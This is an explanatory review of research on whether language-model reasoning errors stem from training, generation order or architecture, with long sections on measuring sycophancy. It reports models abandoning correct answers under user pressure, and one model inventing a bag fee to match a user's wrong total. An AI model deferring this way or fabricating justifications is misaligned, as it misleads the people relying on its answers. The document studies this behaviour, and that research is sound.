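# Training-Induced and Architectural Sources of Reasoning Errors in Language Models

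## How does a language model produce an answer, and where can an error enter?

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have gone through further training. They now solve research problems in mathematics, yet they still make reasoning errors, such as getting a sum wrong or abandoning a correct answer because the user objected to it. Some of these errors come from training, which may have rewarded the wrong thing or supplied misleading examples. Others may arise because the model writes one token at a time and cannot erase what it has written, or because the network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. These causes need different remedies. Better training examples won't help a network that cannot carry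 out the computation, and a bigger network may go on agreeing with its users if training rewarded agreement.

### Training

According to *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), the prompt enters the network as a sequence of tokens. Each of several dozen layers computes an internal state for every position in the sequence. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions but not at later ones. The network predicts the next token from the state at the last position after the final layer. One trip through the layers, called a forward pass or simply a pass, yields one token.

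Training starts with next-token prediction on a very large body of text. For a document $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and a model that assigns probabilities $q$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(q) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right]$$

as Cao and Vempala (2025) write it in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. In words, the model pays a penalty whenever it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The preceding text always comes from the document itself. Suppose the document contains "17 × 24 = 408" and the tokeniser splits numbers into digits. A model that would have written 3 as the first digit pays for the mistake, but the training then supplies the correct 4 and asks for the digit after it. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, insist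 on keeping it apart from autoregressive generation, where the model reads back its own earlier tokens, right or wrong. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) notes a second difference: training scores every token, while someone who puts a problem to the model cares about the final answer.

This stage produces a base model. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a well-documented example because the institute released the data and the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then training on long documents. The 100 billion tokens deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning, so a base model of this kind has already been trained on assistant-style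 text before anyone turns it into an assistant.

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training, still with teacher forcing, on example conversations and solutions. Preference training replaces the goal of predicting the next token in existing text with that of producing responses a judge prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Olmo 3 uses, has no reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. The model attempts each problem, and training makes the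 successful attempts more likely. There is no teacher forcing at this stage, so the model learns from contexts it generated itself.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe for models that reason at length. The studies it surveys suggest that this recipe leaves the depth of computation per token about the same as in the base model, and that the gains come from longer written reasoning.

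### Generation and the chain rule

*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes generation as a loop. A tokeniser converts the prompt into tokens, and the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks the highest-scoring token or draws one at random, weighted by probability. The program appends the chosen token to the context and runs the network again, until a stop token or a length limit ends the loop. The same loop produces a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, and adds it to the context, where later passes can use it. A model can write that its last step was wrong and start over, but the wrong step stays in the context because the loop never deletes tokens.

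For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the chain rule of probability gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

If a model gives 4 a probability of 0.9 as the first digit of 408, 0 a probability of 0.95 after the 4, and 8 a probability of 0.99 after the 40, then the probability of the whole answer is the product of the three, about 0.85. This rule holds for any distribution over answers, however the answers were produced. For example, a mathematician may plan a proof backwards from its conclusion, but the finished proofs still have a distribution, and next-token probabilities can be calculated from it. A model with exactly those probabilities, sampling from left to right, would produce the same proofs at the same rates as the mathematician. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the chain-rule defence of next-token prediction,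 and it shows that writing from left to right does not by itself have to cause errors.

The chain rule lets a left-to-right model represent any distribution over text, but training may not find the right probabilities, small mistakes in them may add up over a long answer, and computing them may take far too long. Cao and Vempala illustrate the last problem with the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that can work in any order picks two primes, multiplies them, and prints the product followed by the primes. A left-to-right writer that has only its visible text to go on must print the product first and then factor it, and for large enough numbers there is no known efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) extends the example to every function that is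 easy to compute and hard to invert. Better training would not remove the problem, because the proof covers even a sampler whose designer knows the target distribution in full. A sampler that can insert tokens anywhere avoids it by writing the primes first and then putting their product in front of them. The chain rule holds for either order, but the amount of computation each term needs changes. Few everyday questions involve a problem this hard, but the example shows that a model may be able to represent a distribution without being able to compute it efficiently.

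### Four things that "architectural" can mean

Writers on reasoning errors often use "architectural" or "autoregressive" to cover several different sources of error. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a class of "fundamental" failures as usually intrinsic to the architecture. It includes human-like cognitive biases in this class, but traces them to the pretraining text, causal attention (which lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens), and RLHF. All three may contribute, but only causal attention is part of the architecture. A developer could replace the pretraining text or the RLHF raters without changing the architecture.

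It helps to distinguish the training objective (what the loss or reward measures), the training data, the network design and the generation procedure, which are easy to confuse, as multiplication shows. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on multiplication problems, a varying share of which included every step of the school method while the rest gave only the answer. The models quickly learned to multiply when every example included the steps. When only 10 or 25 per cent did, accuracy stayed near zero through pretraining and then rose to 100 per cent under reinforcement learning. *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* (UChicago News) describes a two-layer network that failed completely to multiply without written steps under standard training. The same network reached 99 per cent accuracy when trained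 with an added objective that taught it to track running sums.

Network design varies too. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has begun to use recurrent depth in its Astra model, which means sending tokens through the layers more than once. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calls this a tiny tweak. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani found that GPT-6 Astra could answer questions linking four or five facts with no written reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed about two or three. The two models probably differ in more than the looping, so the improvement can't be attributed to looping alone. The comparison does show that how much reasoning a model can do in one pass varies between models and can change within a year.

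This gives three kinds of error, defined by what would change them. A *training-induced error* changes when the training objective or data change while the network and generation procedure stay the same. A *generation error* changes when the model generates its output in a different order or has different access to its own earlier output. An *architectural limit* is a computation that a network of a given design cannot perform in one pass, however it is trained. By these definitions, both multiplication failures were training-induced, although in each case the output made the network look incapable of the task.

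An architectural limit is the hardest source of error to prove. An error counts as training-induced if a single change in training affects it, but calling it an architectural limit requires ruling out every possible way of training the model. According to *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), better supervision cannot overcome a limit on what a network can express, but a network's ability to express a solution is little evidence that training will find it. The definitions also overlap, since some errors decrease with new training data and decrease further when the model writes its output in a different order. Boman warns that when an intervention reduces errors, it shows that the errors are sensitive to that intervention but does not identify a root cause.

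### An example: 17 × 24

A user writes "I think 17 × 24 is 418", and the model agrees. The correct product is 408. At least four explanations fit.

A model that agrees with a user's wrong multiplication may have learned to do so from text, where people who state a calculation are usually right and the next speaker usually agrees. Preference training may also have rewarded agreement because raters liked it. Another possibility is that the model happened to generate "Yes" first, then produced a justification because every later token had to follow that "Yes". Finally, the multiplication may be too long to compute in one pass, leaving the model without a correct answer to defend. Agreement learned from text or preference training would be a training-induced error, and agreement that followed from a chance "Yes" would be a generation error. Failure to compute the product would be an architectural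 limit only if no training could enable the model to do it in one pass.

Three changes to the set-up distinguish these explanations: deleting the user's remark and asking for the product, letting the model write out its working, and giving the base model the original exchange.

| Explanation | Remark removed | Base model, remark kept | Working allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference learned from text | 408 | Agrees with 418 as well | May still agree |
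| Reward for agreement | 408 | Agrees less often, or not at all | May still agree |
| Wrong first token, then justification | Usually 408 | Agrees whenever it opens with "Yes" | 408, if the working comes before the verdict |
| Too long for one pass | Wrong, though perhaps not 418 | Wrong | 408 |

Removing the user's remark is the quickest way to check whether the model can do the arithmetic. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use a very similar example, "I believe 18-12 = 5", and analyse only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) instead used false sums at least 100,000 times too large, which a model could hardly mistake for true ones. A user who says 418 is off by only ten, so inability to do the arithmetic is a more plausible alternative explanation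 here.

How much a model's arithmetic suffers without written working depends on the model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), models multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers with no working. Qwen3.5-397B, from Alibaba's Qwen family, got 90.6 per cent of the products right when the prompt included ten solved examples. Yet in *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), a model from the same family got only half of its two-digit products right when it had to reply with the number alone. The wrong answer can also help identify the cause, because a model that merely fails at the arithmetic is unlikely to land on exactly 418, the user's figure. In *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), GPT-3.5 faced a hard problem with a misleading hint and answered $11,250, which matched neither the correct answer nor the hint. An exact match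 with the user's figure suggests that the remark caused the error, although a model that cannot do the multiplication might also copy the figure because it has no better answer.

Testing the base model helps distinguish deference learned by imitation from agreement rewarded in later training. Imitation alone can produce deference. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which users offer correct answers and the assistant confirms them. The resulting model also confirmed wrong answers, although it was never rewarded for agreement. That fine-tuning set was narrow, so the result doesn't show how much deference a model learns from ordinary pretraining text. Testing a base model may not settle this either, because if Olmo 3's base model agreed with 418, the habit might come from the instruction data in its later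 pretraining. A model can also answer wrongly when its internal states encode the right answer. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the internal states of several models and could identify the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in all of them, but several base models answered badly until post-training fixed their answers.

Writing out the working is the least decisive of the three changes. A model that does so may still defer to a user's wrong answer. In one case in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, GPT-5.1 had to price eight apples at $2 each. It did the arithmetic correctly, noted that the user had got 19, and answered 19, inventing a bag fee to cover the difference. Arithmetic errors can also remain. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B worked out 62 × 79 with no user remark to mislead it. It wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4340, but added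 them to get 4858 instead of 4898. After further reinforcement learning, the model got the same sum right.

How much a model benefits from writing out its working may depend on training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested three successive Olmo 3 checkpoints on addition problems, with and without working. Only the last checkpoint, which followed reinforcement learning, gained significantly from working, by 6.2 percentage points, though its gain did not differ significantly from that of the SFT checkpoint. All three were more accurate when given the last checkpoint's working. A model that writes out its working and still gets 17 × 24 wrong may therefore lack practice at writing useful working, so its failure does not rule out that the product was too long to compute in one pass.

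The two causes can also combine. Preference training might make "Yes" a more likely opening, and the tokens after it might then justify it. Such a model would answer 408 without the remark, its base model would agree less often, and it would do better if it worked through the problem before giving a verdict. These results fit a reward for agreement and a wrong first token equally well. Measuring how much each contributes would require changing the training while holding the first token fixed.

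## What kinds of experiment can show where an error comes from?

To find out where an error comes from, researchers change one suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the error rate moves. Boman writes this as a difference between two error rates:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[E(Y,x)] - \mathbb{E}[E(Y^{I},x)]$$

Here $x$ is a task, $Y$ is the model's usual output, $Y^{I}$ is its output after the intervention $I$, and $E$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a model gets 40 per cent of its sums wrong, but only 10 per cent when it writes out its working, then Δ is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. It is hard to keep everything else the same, because almost any change to a language model alters several things at once. At least one disagreement about the origin of sycophancy turned out to depend largely on prompt format.

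### From a diagnosis to a test

When a model miscounts the letters in a word, people often blame tokenisation, because the model receives tokens of several letters each instead of single letters. Boman designed a framework to turn such claims into experiments. It divides text generation into seven stores of information, which Boman calls tapes, after the tapes of a Turing machine:

- the raw prompt
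- the token history, meaning the prompt tokens and everything the model has written since
- the tokeniser's rules
- the model's weights and settings
- the internal states of the current pass
- the token scores and the choice of the next token
- the text that the user sees

If a particular stage causes the errors, then changing one store and letting the rest of the process run as usual should change the error rate.

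If tokenisation causes a model to miscount how often a letter occurs in a word, accuracy should change when the same word is split into a different but equally valid sequence of tokens. If the counting itself is hard, accuracy should fall as the word gets longer or the letter recurs more often, even among words with the same number of tokens. If the model lacks an intermediate step, a correct letter-by-letter spelling in the context should raise accuracy, and a corrupted one should lower it. Multi-letter tokens don't make counting impossible, because a model could memorise how often each letter occurs in each token and add up the counts. Typing the word with spaces between its letters is a poor test of tokenisation, since it changes the text as well as the tokens.

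Boman has not yet reported results from these tests. All of the proposed interventions act on a finished model, so they can't show what training contributed. Research on training and generation mostly uses five designs, three of which change the training or compare its stages.

| Design | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing checkpoints of one model | Stage of training | Network design, test questions |
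| Exchanging fine-tuning data between base models | Base model or data, one at a time | Fine-tuning method, test questions |
| Editing the model's history | Earlier text in the context | Weights, question, selection rule |
| Training matched models with different generation orders | Order of writing | Training text and model size |
| Reading and steering internal activations | Internal state at a chosen point | Weights, prompt |

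### Comparing checkpoints

A later checkpoint is trained from an earlier one, so any difference between them must come from the training in between. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, for example, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every major checkpoint of three open models. But a new training stage usually changes the data, the objective and the prompt format together, and the format alone can create a difference. Comparing checkpoints therefore shows when the behaviour changed, but not which of these changes caused it.

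Two papers with the same first author, published three months apart, illustrate the problem. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested base models and their post-trained versions on the same multiple-choice prompts. Some prompts included a cue for a wrong option, such as a user saying the answer was C. The researchers counted a flip whenever a model chose the right option without the cue but the cued option with it. The Llama 3.1 8B base model flipped 11 times and its post-trained version about 5,950 times. Four of the five model families showed this kind of gap, and the researchers concluded that post-training was largely responsible.

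In October, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) argued instead in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that giving a base model and its post-trained version identical chat-format prompts is not an equally fair test of both, because the format includes markers for the user's and the assistant's turns that may be largely unfamiliar to the base model. Four of six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to flip when a cue was added. When both versions of each model used chat format, post-training seemed to increase flipping in four models. In plain text, which is familiar to both versions, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of those four.

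Counting only the questions that a model answers correctly without the cue removes the difference in accuracy, but not in format. The July paper did this for Olmo 2 and still found that the flip rate rose from 5.3 per cent in the base model to 57.7 per cent after SFT. In plain text, the October paper found a rise from 33 per cent in the base model to 43 per cent in the final model. This rise was no longer statistically significant when the researchers scored the written answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters. The papers used different mixes of cues, so format may not explain the whole difference between their results.

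The October paper also showed that a base model needs little training to start following cues in chat format. After the researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, it followed cues at least as often as a model that had gone through SFT on 939,000 examples. Someone comparing only the base model with the full SFT model might search those 939,000 examples for sycophantic conversations, even though training on the chat format would have been enough to produce the behavior.

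Two models may answer the same questions correctly but with different degrees of confidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how far a remark shifts a model's answer separately from how confident the model was in that answer beforehand.

Comparing checkpoints also assumes that the base model has not yet learned to behave like an assistant, but base models such as Olmo 3's have already trained on instructions. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development. It gave each checkpoint plain "User" and "Assistant" labels that a base model can read, and flagged those that failed a comprehension test. An opposing opinion from the user at first raised Olmo 3 7B's probability of abandoning an answer by 0.24. Within 2,000 training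 steps after instruction data entered the mixture, the increase was 0.59, while the model was still officially in pretraining.

Qwen2.5 may be another case. In the July experiment, its base model flipped 5,580 times and its post-trained version roughly 3,680 times. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, but their comparison could not test it. Instruction-style text in pretraining does not always have this effect. Apertus 8B had some in its pretraining mixture, yet Huang and Cai found that the model yielded little before SFT.

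### Exchanging fine-tuning data between base models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a design they call cross-tuning to find out where cognitive biases come from. A model with a framing bias, for instance, may prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

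The researchers chose two base models, Olmo-7B and T5-11B, because the training data were public and because fine-tuning had pushed some of the models' biases in opposite directions. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, fine-tuning had moved Olmo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. Olmo's fine-tuning data came from Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's came from Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks written as single questions and answers. The researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2, then fine-tuned each base model on each dataset. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which affect the order of the examples and the starting values of the trainable weights, for a total of twelve models.

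The tests covered 32 biases, 30 of them from a benchmark with 1,000 cases per bias. Each case compares a neutral prompt with one that contains a biasing element. In an anchoring case, for example, the model must choose an allocation level under both prompts, but the second prompt begins with a question about whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1.

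Changing only the random seed moved the bias scores slightly more than it moved scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, so a single fine-tuning run is weak evidence about any one bias. Averages over three seeds were more stable. Their correlation with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models was 0.49 for Olmo and 0.59 for T5.

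To compare the base model's influence with that of the fine-tuning data, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points grouped by each factor. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. When the researchers scored every scenario separately, grouping by base model still gave a higher score than grouping by data (0.066 versus 0.034), though the effect of the data was now statistically significant too. The order was the same for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

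The biases therefore followed the base model more than the fine-tuning data, although scores this close to zero mean that the groups were loose. Olmo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text. T5 has a separate encoder in which attention runs in both directions, whereas Olmo processes text only from left to right. Cross-tuning shows that the base model matters but can't separate the effect of its pretraining data from that of its architecture. Song and colleagues cite the study to support the claim that models inherit cognitive biases from pretraining text, but the experiment can't establish this.

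The result may not carry over to individual questions, or to models that have also gone through preference training. Huang and Cai tried to predict how much the final Tülu 3 8B model would yield to pressure on each question, after allowing for how the earlier models answered without pressure. Using the model's own checkpoint after preference training as a predictor removed 85 per cent of the remaining prediction error, while using a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19 per cent. Two models can thus inherit similar overall tendencies from their base and still fail on different questions.

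### Changing the history or the order of writing

Editing the history means changing text presented to the model as its own earlier output, which lets researchers test whether an early mistake causes later ones. To make every checkpoint start from the same answer, Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", and then had the user object. The inserted text may be something the model would never have produced, and its strangeness may affect the model's response. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned the inserted verdict with an average probability of 0.46 even when the user's reply was neutral. Without a neutral reply for comparison, these reversals would have looked like yielding to pressure.

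Researchers can test whether writing from left to right causes an error by training two models of the same size on the same text and letting only one write in another order. That model is usually a masked diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens over several rounds. This comparison also changes the training objective, since one model learns to predict the next token and the other to predict missing ones. A better control is to run the masked diffusion model twice, once from left to right and once in a free order. The weights are identical in both runs, so a difference in errors must come from the way the model generated its answer.

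### Reading and steering internal activations

A model's internal state at a given layer is a long list of numbers. In their July paper, Gupta and colleagues averaged these states over the cases in which a cue changed a model's answer from right to wrong, and subtracted the average over the cases in which the answer stayed right. The result is a direction in the space of internal states. A new state's position along this direction can help predict whether the cue will change the answer. They tested this on pairs containing one case of each kind, taken from a dataset not used to find the direction. The method correctly identified which case was which 69 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Subtracting the direction from the models' internal states restored 7 to 20 per cent of the correct answers that the cues had overturned, compared with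 under 5 per cent for a random direction.

A classifier that reads a model's internal state may pick up something else, such as how hard the question is, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on the same questions without the cues. A successful reading also doesn't prove that the model uses the information, so researchers also use steering. Neither method shows which training data produced the direction. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly various training datasets activate a sycophancy direction, but they call the result suggestive rather than causally definitive.

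Moving parts between checkpoints connects internal activity to training more directly. The October paper looked for the attention heads (separate attention units within each layer) that carry the effect of a cue. Resetting eight of these heads to their values without the cue reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the flips in three post-trained models, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8 per cent. Copying the base model's weights for the heads into a post-trained model hardly changed how often it followed the cue, so post-training had not created the tendency by rewriting those weights. The researchers also exchanged attention patterns in six middle layers between checkpoints from before and after the final reinforcement learning stage. For cues in which the user suggests an answer, this moved each checkpoint's susceptibility 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's.

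That last result depended heavily on the choice of controls. In Tülu 3, some random sets of layers at first moved the behaviour just as far, because they included a layer containing one of the important heads. With that layer excluded, none of 20 new random sets moved it by as much as 30 per cent. The findings also apply mostly to multiple-choice questions. When models wrote free-form answers, resetting the heads reversed only about 16 per cent of the flips in one model and 7 per cent in another.

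### Predicting errors from the training task

Most of these designs require weights or checkpoints, which companies rarely release for their strongest models. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead worked out what errors to expect from a system trained to predict the next word of internet text, then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for those errors on eleven tasks. They expected the models to do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, and worse when the correct output was improbable text. They expected improbable input to hurt performance too, but less.

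Their argument for the effect of output probability starts from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. Only one plain sentence fits a given coded message, so how common that sentence is should not matter. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some probability to several candidates, and $P(\text{output})$ then favours the one that reads most like ordinary text. GPT-4 decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

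To vary the probability of the output, the researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make the least probable set. On a cipher with a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the high-probability sentences and 13 per cent of the low-probability ones. The corresponding scores for reversing a list of words were 97 and 53 per cent. The frequency of the task also affected accuracy. GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on a shift of one and 76 per cent on a shift of three, both common in textbook examples, but 2 per cent on a shift of two.

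Alphabetical order is about 150 times more common in web text than reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80 per cent when sorting alphabetically and 32 per cent when sorting in reverse. Sorting numbers provided a useful control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending order and 80 per cent on descending. The results for shift ciphers fitted this pattern less well. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text that the researchers examined, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of one and three. They suggest that its training data, which OpenAI has not released, may have contained a different mix of documents.

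McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them. They varied the task but not the training, so their evidence that training caused the errors is indirect. The word "autoregression" in their paper's title can also mislead, because it refers to the training task of predicting the next word. Their argument from Bayes' rule doesn't depend on the order in which a model writes words, and would apply equally to a masked diffusion model that had learned from the same text.

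In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. Its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable outputs to 92 per cent for the most probable. Both figures were far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. The effect of task frequency nearly disappeared on the original tests but returned when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with the letter i. The model also wrote many more reasoning tokens for some rare tasks, even when it was as accurate as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens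 for the second letters.

Newer models have replaced both GPT-4 and o1-preview, so these figures describe only older models. The comparison also changes two things at once. OpenAI trained o1 differently and gave it room to reason before answering, so nobody can tell from the scores how much each contributed. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the remaining effect may arise because the model still favours probable text as it writes, or because it favours lines of reasoning that lead to probable answers.

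### Why a working remedy does not prove the diagnosis

Fixing an error by fine-tuning doesn't show that training caused it, just as relieving a headache with aspirin doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused the headache. Suppose a model tends to open with "Yes" when a user says that 17 × 24 is 418, and then justifies whatever it has opened with. A developer could fine-tune it to open with "No" when a user is wrong, and the error would disappear. But if someone forced the new model to begin with "Yes", it might defend 418 as readily as before. In that case, fine-tuning would have made the wrong opening rare without changing the model's tendency to justify it.

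Changing how a model generates its answer can likewise hide a problem with its training. In the October tests by Gupta and colleagues, letting Tülu 3 8B reason before answering cut the rate at which it gave in to cues from 84 to 10 per cent on arithmetic, but only from 92 to 64 per cent on knowledge questions, where it could not work out the answer afresh. Training had contributed to the error, since the final reinforcement learning stage had made the model more susceptible to cues, but the arithmetic result alone might suggest that the only cause was having to answer at once.

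A remedy may also reduce errors by changing more than the diagnosed fault. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model, Gupta and colleagues cut attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of its normal strength. This removed 75 per cent of the errors that wrong suggestions had added, but also 76 per cent of the accuracy that correct suggestions had added, because it weakened the influence of all suggestions.

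## Does sycophancy exist before preference training?

In the open models whose intermediate checkpoints researchers have tested, sycophancy is already present after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training begins. Researchers disagree about whether it is also present in base models. There is good evidence that base models show mild deference, which means following a wrong claim that the user makes before the model answers. The evidence conflicts on whether they also show capitulation, which means dropping an answer after the user objects to it.

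### The early disagreement

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user with stated views, then asked the models for an opinion on politics, philosophy or language-processing research. As Yao and colleagues recount, large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and RLHF made little difference. Perez and colleagues thought this unsurprising, because internet text contains many conversations between people who share views.

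A year later Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind put the same questions to PaLM, then Google's language model. They reported in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that increasing the model's size from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised agreement with the user by 19.8 per cent, and increasing it to 540 billion raised agreement by another 10 per cent. Instruction tuning had a larger effect. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, repeated the user's view 26 per cent more often than its base model. Instruction tuning is a form of SFT, so agreement had risen without any preference training. Wei and colleagues suggested that the tuning data may not have taught the model to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions.

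In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy. One of them, davinci, agreed with the user 54 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on how the prompt ended; guessing would have given 50 per cent. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly tended to agree with the user.

All of these models are now obsolete. The opinion questions also had no correct answers, so agreeing with the user was not necessarily an error. Newer studies mostly use factual questions and open models with published checkpoints.

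### Gap, push and flip

Yao and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting how often models change their answers. The count depends both on how strongly a remark moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. To separate the two, let $\hat{a}$ be the answer a model prefers when it sees only the question, $x$ the option that a remark $s$ names, and $p_0$ and $p$ the model's probabilities without and with the remark. Then

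$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat{a}) - \log p_0(x)$$

$$\text{gap}(s) = \log p(\hat{a} \mid s) - \log p(x \mid s)$$

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s)$$

The gap is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, and the push is how much the remark reduces that lead. A flip occurs when $x$ becomes the most probable option, which can happen only if the push is at least $\text{gap}_0$.

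Suppose two models are asked whether 17 × 24 is 408 or 418, and the user says "I think the answer is 418".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 408 without the remark | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Gap without the remark | 1.39 | 3.89 |
| Push | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gap with the remark | −0.61 | 1.89 |
| Probability of 408 with the remark | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Answer | 418 | 408 |

The remark pushes both models equally hard, but only model A flips. If B were the post-trained version of A, someone who counted flips would conclude that post-training had made the model less sycophantic. B's larger lead would also make B harder for a user to correct when it was wrong.

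Yao and colleagues measured these quantities in 13 checkpoints, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Only OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 have published checkpoints between the base and the released model. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU. Each question appeared once alone and 80 times with a sentence in front of it. The researchers used 40 kinds of sentence, each in two versions, one naming the correct option and one naming a wrong option. They measured sycophancy on the questions that a model answered correctly without an added sentence, using the versions that named a wrong option.

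Post-training multiplied the preferred answer's lead over the runner-up by between two and twenty, depending on the model and dataset, while accuracy on three of the four datasets changed by only a few percentage points. Model size had less effect on the lead. In plain text, the median lead was 3.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and 5.0 for the post-trained 8-billion-parameter model. A given remark shifted answers with large and small leads by similar amounts, within a factor of two or three, so whether an answer flipped depended mostly on its lead. The post-trained models flipped less often than their base models, although the remarks shifted their answers at least as much.

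De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans had split flips the same way, under different names, in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (June 2026), which covered 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They also found that post-training mainly widened the lead. Small post-trained models could be less robust to flips than their base versions, while large ones were usually more robust. They mostly compared base models with finished ones, so their results can't show which stage of post-training was responsible.

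### Deference in base models

Yao and colleagues tested whether base models already weigh a claim by its source. They ranked the sentences by average push, then checked ten comparisons in each base model and its released descendant. For instance, a professor's statement should push harder than that of a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and "I'm quite sure the answer is B" should push harder than "I think the answer might be B". Across five lineages and four datasets, the direction was the same in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. Not every direction was sensible, since a user who insisted on an answer pushed harder than a professor who stated one.

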